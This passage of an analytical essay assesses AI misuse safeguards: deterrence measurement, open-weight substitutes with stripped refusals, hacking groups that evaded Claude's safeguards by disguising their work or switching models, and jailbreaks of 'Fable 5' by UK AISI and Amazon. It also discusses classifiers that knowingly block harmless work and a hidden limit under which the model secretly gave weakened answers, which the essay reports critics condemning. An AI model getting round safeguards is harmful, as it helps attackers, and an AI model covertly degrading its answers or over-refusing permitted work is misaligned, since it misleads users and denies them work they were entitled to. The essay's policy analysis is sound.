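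The most successful misusers are also missing from the recorded cases. The Indian Express reports that some people who find a new jailbreak keep it to themselves so that the developer won't fix it. Others may never do anything that a monitor would notice. Developers also decide what to publish, and they gain more from describing a campaign they stopped than one they overlooked for a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers differ in how much they share.

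Refusal rates are also flawed because they count requests rather than people. A 95% refusal rate could mean that one person asked 20 times and got a harmful answer once, or that 20 people asked once each and 19 gave up after being refused. A developer could publish the share of flagged users who eventually got a harmful answer, which would be more informative and would use data it already has.

### How to measure deterrence

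The evidence doesn't show what share of would-be misusers stop, and a developer could start by studying what people do after a refusal. It could randomly assign users whose requests it has blocked to receive a plain refusal, a warning that it may review their account, or a 24-hour lock, then record how many try again, how many eventually get through and how many never return. Every group would get at least the existing safeguard, so the experiment itself wouldn't give anyone dangerous help. The 24-hour lock would also test whether a forced wait works on chatbot users as it seems to on gun buyers.

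Blocked users who never return may have switched to another service, so several developers would have to compare records. They could match coded versions of account details, without revealing users' identities to each other, and count how many people blocked by one company soon made similar requests to another. This would still miss anyone who used different details or switched to a model on their own computer.

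The experiment would also have to count harm outside the chat window, which is feasible for fraud and fake images. If several developers agreed to introduce a new restriction in randomly chosen countries first and in the rest six months later, researchers could compare complaints to banks, reports to the police and images on social media between the two groups, much as they compared states with different gun laws. Grok would have been a good opportunity if somebody had collected daily counts on X, on Grok's own app and on rival services from November 2025 onward.

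None of these methods would work for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare that a restriction could prevent half of them for ten years without detectably changing the numbers. Researchers can instead run an uplift trial, in which they give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills and see who completes it.

The AI Security Institute has run one such comparison, in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions of those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. Carrying out such instructions is much harder than writing them.

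To measure a safeguard, a trial needs three groups: one with the internet alone (success rate *I*), one with an unprotected model (*U*) and one with the protected model (*P*). The share of the uplift that the safeguard removes is

(*U* − *P*) / (*U* − *I*).

If volunteers succeeded 10% of the time without the model, 30% with the model but no safeguard, and 15% with the safeguarded model, the safeguard would have removed 75% of the uplift. The volunteers would need enough time to look for workarounds and an incentive to succeed, such as a cash prize.

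Such a trial would be expensive because researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 15% from one of 10%. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of uplift trials also depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. But it describes automated tests as poor models of real misuse, in which a person reads an answer, tries something and comes back with another question. A trial with human volunteers captures that process, even if a student paid to take part for a weekend has less time and a weaker motive than someone who has a grievance and two years to act on it.

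## Open-weight models as substitutes for restricted ones

If Claude refuses someone's request, he can download another company's model and run it himself. If that model is just as capable and complies with every request, the refusals, classifiers and bans on hosted models may delay him by little more than an afternoon. The OxyContin case showed that the effect of a restriction depends heavily on the substitute. For a substitute AI model, the relevant factors are how readily it complies, how capable it is, and how much money and skill he needs to run it.

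### What a developer can't take back

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer can do none of this when someone runs a model on their own computer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, says that publishing a model permanently removes these options. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its official copy in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed online.

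Open-weight models may be trained to refuse harmful requests, but people can remove those refusals, often quickly and cheaply. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, the two models whose refusals had been removed by third parties complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the organisation has since tested more than 130 models. Three in five failed, including every model whose safeguards had been removed. The standard was strict, since a single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject counted as a failure. The effect of removing safeguards is clearer in the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small models, which got 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them.

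Versions of popular models stripped of their safeguards appear online less than three days after release. In September 2026 the largest public repository, Hugging Face, had more than 29,000 entries advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. That figure doesn't show how many people use these models, and many of those who do will have harmless purposes. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people shouldn't equate "abliterated" (stripped) with "harmful", because refusals also block useful work.

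The test measured whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it. A model that complies may still give poor answers. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and contains far less knowledge than a leading model, and stripping a model's safeguards can make it worse at other tasks. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using these models. This is only mildly reassuring, because such use is hard to detect.

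### How far behind the substitute is

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag in general capability at four months in May 2026. On Epoch's index, the gap was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

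The lag in hacking seems to be slightly longer. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI had fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results may slightly understate their ability.

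In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened.

A lag matters more when models are improving quickly. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that rates hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months. If *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time, the substitute can handle tasks

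2^(−*L*/*D*)

times as long as the leading model can. With both at 5.7 months, that is half as long. UK AISI's range of four to seven months would give 61% to 43%. A misuser who switches therefore loses a good deal, but far from everything.

This calculation assumes smooth progress, but progress in 2026 was uneven. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will make similar jumps.

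#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a licence that lets other companies run the model.

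The evaluators had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), it never achieved the most serious result in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

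Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so its average of 17 steps may understate the risk. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried 20 equally weak networks would have an 88% chance of completing the attack on at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). However, ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The best closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

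### Running a very large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take 44 of them. Renting 16 data-centre chips instead, at an illustrative $3 an hour each, would cost about $1,150 a day, or $35,000 a month. A teenager who wants a fake nude could not afford that or keep the system running. A ransomware gang or a cult as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could afford it, but would also need someone who could keep the system running.

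Most people who want a large open-weight model therefore pay a company to host it, often at a low price. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. But a misuser who pays a host is again using somebody else's servers, so the host can keep records and close his account. Hosts can choose not to do this, and one in a country with lax rules could offer a model stripped of its safeguards to anybody.

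Smaller models avoid this problem but are less capable. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. The familiar four-month lag thus applies to people who can rent a cluster or trust a hosting provider. Someone who insists on running a model at home for complete privacy may be up to a year behind.

### Which tools misusers choose

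If restrictions merely moved misuse to open-weight models, we would expect many people to misuse those models, as they do to make child sexual abuse images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. It examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The main tools were open-weight image generators, above all Stable Diffusion.

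Stable Diffusion also shows that releasing a safer model does not necessarily stop people from using an older, less safe one. In November 2022 its developer, Stability AI, released version 2, which was worse at producing explicit images because the company had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Users complained, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that the older version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images.

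Other misusers, however, did not switch to open-weight models. Stable Diffusion had been available for more than three years when Grok's users began using it to undress people in photos on a large scale, and nearly all of them could in principle have used an open-weight model already. Grok's popularity therefore shows that some people who would misuse an easier tool had not turned to a freely available substitute. It doesn't show how much of the difference was due to effort, because Grok offered an audience as well as convenience.

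#### Criminal and state hackers

Hackers seem to use whichever models work, whether restricted or open-weight. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four groups that attacked targets including healthcare organisations in Argentina between May and August. The security company CrowdStrike could see which models the groups used because all four had left their servers open to the internet. They mostly used versions of Claude, a hosted model with safeguards, which they got past by presenting their work as legitimate. They also used DeepSeek's open-weight models.

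This counts against the idea that restrictions drive serious criminals away from hosted models, but it is hardly a success for the restrictions. The hackers may have used Claude because it was better or more convenient, or because its safeguards were too weak to be worth avoiding. If the safeguards were too weak, stronger ones would push more hackers towards open-weight models, so current habits are a poor guide to what hackers would do then. CrowdStrike's sample is also skewed towards careless groups, because a gang that ran a private model on a well-secured server would be much harder to find.

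The groups almost always used older models, partly to save money. According to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*, their attacks relied on speed and scale, exploited common, preventable weaknesses, and used no new hacking techniques. A six-month lag offers little protection against people willing to use older models.

Some hackers switch between hosted AI services. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes a group that targeted more than 400 Latin American institutions and tried another model whenever one refused. Anthropic has since blocked the group's access to Claude. The group also used an agent from Moonshot, but the researchers who uncovered the campaign were still trying to contact Moonshot.

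A more recent campaign relied mainly on an open-weight model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a China-linked group used DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks in October, and CrowdStrike confirmed it got into nine, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A researcher at Google called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and saw no evidence of hacking without human direction. These reports don't establish whether the group ran DeepSeek itself or used a hosted version, which would determine whether any company could have cut off its access.

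### Displaced misuse or a few months' lead

Sceptics can reasonably argue that limits on hosted models do little about ordinary cybercrime, because open-weight models are cheap and good enough for it, and their safeguards are easy to remove. In the formula for total harm, *k* is then close to 1, and misusers who switch to open-weight models also become harder to monitor. Limits on hosted models can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face had to use open-weight models to investigate an attack on its servers because advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help.

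The case for restrictions is stronger where misuse requires the newest capability, because holding it back for a few months gives defenders time to use it first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that early access to Mythos Preview helped the organization find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An earlier search with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had led to fixes for 22. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights on the first day, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time.

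But a fix protects users only once it's installed. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A fix reveals where the flaw was, so publishing it before users can install it may help attackers more than defenders. Firefox updates itself on most computers within days, but hospital equipment can go unpatched for years, so a six-month lead may not help the people who run it.

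The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports opposing views on whether openness favours defence. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks it does because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

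#### Whether the predicted disaster happened

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. He expected security incidents to accelerate, but did not expect a new class of disaster. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A run of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks, called "Black October", followed. He still largely holds his view, but says he is nervous about it.

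Lambert's test may be less informative than he thinks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. If Epoch's lag of six to seven months is counted back from then, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. A quiet September would then be weak evidence about the effects of an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. The October disclosures are ambiguous too, because defenders who find and report a flaw add to the count just as attackers do. Lambert rightly notes that an attacker using Epoch's exploit would still have to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website.

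This evidence doesn't show how much a lead over open-weight models would help in biology. UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. Mozilla can fix a browser in weeks, but developing vaccines and building stockpiles usually takes years. Toner's argument about adaptation buffers implies that even if the lag in biology were also four to seven months, it would help only if that work were already well advanced.

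### Filtering the training data

Since people can undo a model's training to refuse, some developers try to keep the model from learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers filtered out documents relevant to biological weapons before training, which took less than 1% of the total computing, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards did.

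But a filtered model can use information it never learned if a misuser supplies the right document or connects the model to a search tool. Filtering still adds friction, because this takes more work than asking a question and a novice may not know which document to look for. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to Kimi K3, which is about 400 times as large.

Hacking is harder to filter than biology because it overlaps more with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed hacking material, but not general coding, from two stages of training for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that a test version without these measures scored 90.5% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while the released model scored 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. These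 are Moonshot's own figures, and they don't show how quickly someone could teach the model the removed material.

Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps since their government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Withholding weights lets a developer keep using all its other safeguards, whereas a two-week delay helps only the organisations that are warned and act in time.

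A new filter can't restrict models that are already public. Anyone who dislikes the limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro can still download Kimi K3, as Stable Diffusion's users went back to version 1.5. Moonshot's filter can therefore keep from them only the hacking ability that its models would have gained since July.

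## Costs to legitimate users, and vetted access

A restriction on a hosted model burdens its legitimate users even if every serious misuser has already switched to an open-weight model. The size of that burden depends largely on how cautiously the developer sets its classifiers, because a given classifier can catch more harmful requests only by blocking more harmless ones.

### Anthropic's safety margin

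When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knowingly blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. It also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because someone who only just gets past the classifiers will usually reach something in the margin, such as help finding a software flaw that other models can also find.

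Blocked requests about hacking, biology or chemistry go to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. A legitimate user loses less this way than from a refusal, but a misuser also gets whatever help the weaker model will give. Anthropic chooses the substitute, so it can pick one with a low *k* in the formula for total harm, whereas Purdue could not choose what people took instead of OxyContin.

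At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.26% of requests were blocked. But the average can combine very different experiences, such as those of a novelist who might never see a block and a virologist who could see one in nearly every session.

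Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the first group, requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. They also block the second, high-risk dual-use work, which includes penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The third group, routine defensive work such as fixing known flaws or taking malware apart, should get through. The classifiers still block a large fraction of the fourth, low-risk dual-use work such as scanning public systems. Penetration testers are affected most, because they do what attackers do and only the owner's permission makes it legitimate.

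The safeguards did well in early tests. According to Anthropic, one outside tester got no help with any single harmful request about cyberattacks, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. Outsiders hoping for a reward found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. None of these tests compared a wide margin with a narrow one, so they don't show how much of the protection came from blocking harmless requests.

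A later change does show the trade-off. A reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so professional biologists gained little.

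Anthropic explains that legitimate research often includes dangerous steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled person planning a weapon can describe the project in the same terms.

The company also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. By this reasoning, the earlier release gave programmers access sooner without taking anything away from biologists, who could still use the older models. This is convincing for a temporary block, but less so the longer the block lasts, because a better classifier might have been ready by then.

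The 85% figure measures only the burden on users. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but this doesn't quantify how many more of them now get through.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Most blocks can be mistakes even when harmful requests are more common than one in a million. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of these and 1% of the rest. It would stop 95 harmful requests and block about 10,000 legitimate ones (0.01 × 999,900).

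If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

In the example, only about 0.9% of blocks are correct, and the rest stop legitimate requests. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

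Widening the safety margin can block far more legitimate requests per harmful request caught than this average suggests. Suppose that a wider margin catches 98 harmful requests instead of 95, but wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests instead of 1%. The original margin blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one it catches, while the wider margin blocks about 3,300 more for each of the three extra harmful requests. If each wrongly blocked request wastes two minutes of someone's time, the wider margin wastes about 330 more hours, which would be worthwhile only to prevent a severe harm.

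### Complaints from security teams

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". If a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to study it by hand, possibly while an attack is under way. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions on its work.

Talos's main example is Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its own servers. Talos says that switching to an open-weight model delayed the response, but it doesn't say by how long, and its account is second-hand. Most organisations would find such a switch harder than Hugging Face did, because Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models.

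Talos overstates its case when it says that attackers face none of this penalty. The hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied still relied mostly on Claude and had to disguise their work to use it. Talos recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse them, which would provide better evidence than anecdotes. It also suggests automatically sending refused requests to a model that the team controls.

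Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company was being deliberately conservative and might divert some legitimate security work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". His complaint is more persuasive than Talos's because his employer had an interest in defending the safeguards.

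### Hidden limits

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, when the system detected requests about developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train one. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's original estimate that this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

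The stated purpose was to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. That is a broader aim than stopping people from using Fable 5 to cause harm directly, and many of the people affected were Anthropic's competitors.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's case for hiding a safeguard. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and have fewer false positives. Secrecy has a real advantage, because a misuser who is visibly blocked knows at once that the attempt has failed, while one who gets a plausible but poor answer may not. Makers of banknote detectors keep their detection rules secret for a similar reason.

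A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. An engineer who gets a notice can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer might spend a week on a bad design or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Anthropic would also hear about fewer of its mistakes, which makes a claim of "very few false positives" hard to check.

The loss of trust also extends well beyond the affected requests. Only about 300 requests in a million would have triggered the limit, but anyone doing similar work had reason to wonder whether it had caused each poor answer they received. Anthropic gained little secrecy, since it had published that the limit existed and a suspicious developer could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

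Critics objected to the motive as well as the method. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the same kind of research. Such suspicions are hard to answer when limits are secret, because outsiders can't check whether a limit targets dangerous work or just work that competes with the company's own.

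Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the limit visible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these requests now go to an Opus model, as blocked biology requests do. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

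### Letting some people through

Knowing who is asking can help where a classifier can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal. Under Wybitul's proposal for vetted access, the developer refuses ambiguous requests by default and sets a check that users must pass to get each category of information. An identity check, at less than $2 per user, might unlock moderately risky biology, while the riskiest would require a biosafety certificate. This would also hinder someone who splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces, because they would still need credentials.

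If the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, but extending the checks to information that is now freely available would burden legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The proposal is theoretical, and he hasn't tested whether the checks would keep out people who intend misuse.

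In the earlier example, suppose half of the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests come from people who could pass a check. Vetting would reduce that number to 5,000. If two of the 95 harmful requests the developer blocked also come from people who could pass, it would block 93 instead. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what those two people can do.

#### The programmes so far

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April by giving selected cyber defenders Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release generally. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that by June the program had roughly 200 partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by Anthropic's count. The partners then got Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but not its limits on hacking.

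Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of the three levels of access set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
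| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details. For Red Team Access, they also give evidence of their work, such as an industry accreditation or staff with recognised qualifications. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Anthropic prohibits some uses at every level, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage.

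Approved organisations have to secure their accounts too, because anyone who stole one would gain its permissions. For example, at least every seven days they must replace the digital keys that connect their software to Claude. Anthropic also normally keeps records of what approved users do so it can look for misuse.

OpenAI also vets security researchers and gave approved ones a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, Axios reports. In April it had already restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). It has also limited who can use the most powerful hacking features of GPT-6 Astra.

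#### What the checks can miss

Vetting can be quick. AppSec Santa describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of its programme. Quick approval helps honest users, but it is reassuring only if a dishonest applicant would have failed the same check.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to the checks that banks must make on their customers. He also hints that access to Mythos has extended beyond the approved companies, but he gives no details, so this isn't good evidence of a leak. A count of approved users whom Anthropic later removed for misuse would be more informative.

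An identity check also doesn't reveal what a qualified person intends to do. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed a credentials check. Vetting doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model, either. According to Anthropic's system card, a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities.

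#### Who is shut out

Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Wybitul warns that requiring certificates that aren't available in every country would exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests that developers approve them manually in the meantime.

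Biologists waited longer for access than security professionals did. In August, Anthropic still limited professional biology work to its Opus models and had just enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists. That programme is now taking applications, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model for vetted organisations in both fields.

Vetting also reduces people's privacy, since it links their names to what they ask. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that some may go elsewhere to avoid it. Even customers who never apply lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

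These programmes also give AI companies power over the businesses that depend on access. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that is granted access may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match, while the AI company earns money from that access. Smaller organisations could still benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a plan to build the model into existing security tools, which might reach a hospital that would never have applied for access itself.

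## The Fable 5 dispute and the standard for catastrophic misuse

Anthropic gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, yet researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards within days of launch. The US government responded by cutting off foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic argued that every safeguard has similar gaps. The two sides disagreed about how much protection is enough when a single successful misuse could do great harm.

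### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says it had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials later complained that Anthropic hadn't waited for a planned clearinghouse that could have approved the model. The clearinghouse came from an order President Trump had recently issued, which called for supposedly voluntary oversight.

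Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, wrote on launch day that the institute had developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got malicious answers from Fable 5 to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several malicious steps. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) at first linked this work to the government's order, but most accounts link the order to Amazon.

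In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials.

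The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third account, from the White House adviser David Sacks, who said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

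The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

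On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that probably no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. Anthropic therefore tried to keep any jailbreak of Fable 5 either narrow or very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch any that remained. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

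Anthropic also argued that this bypass gave nobody anything new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and reached a similar conclusion. According to her statement, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused their first request but eventually did ordinary repair work, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. More than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked the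 government to lift the controls, because other models could find flaws too.

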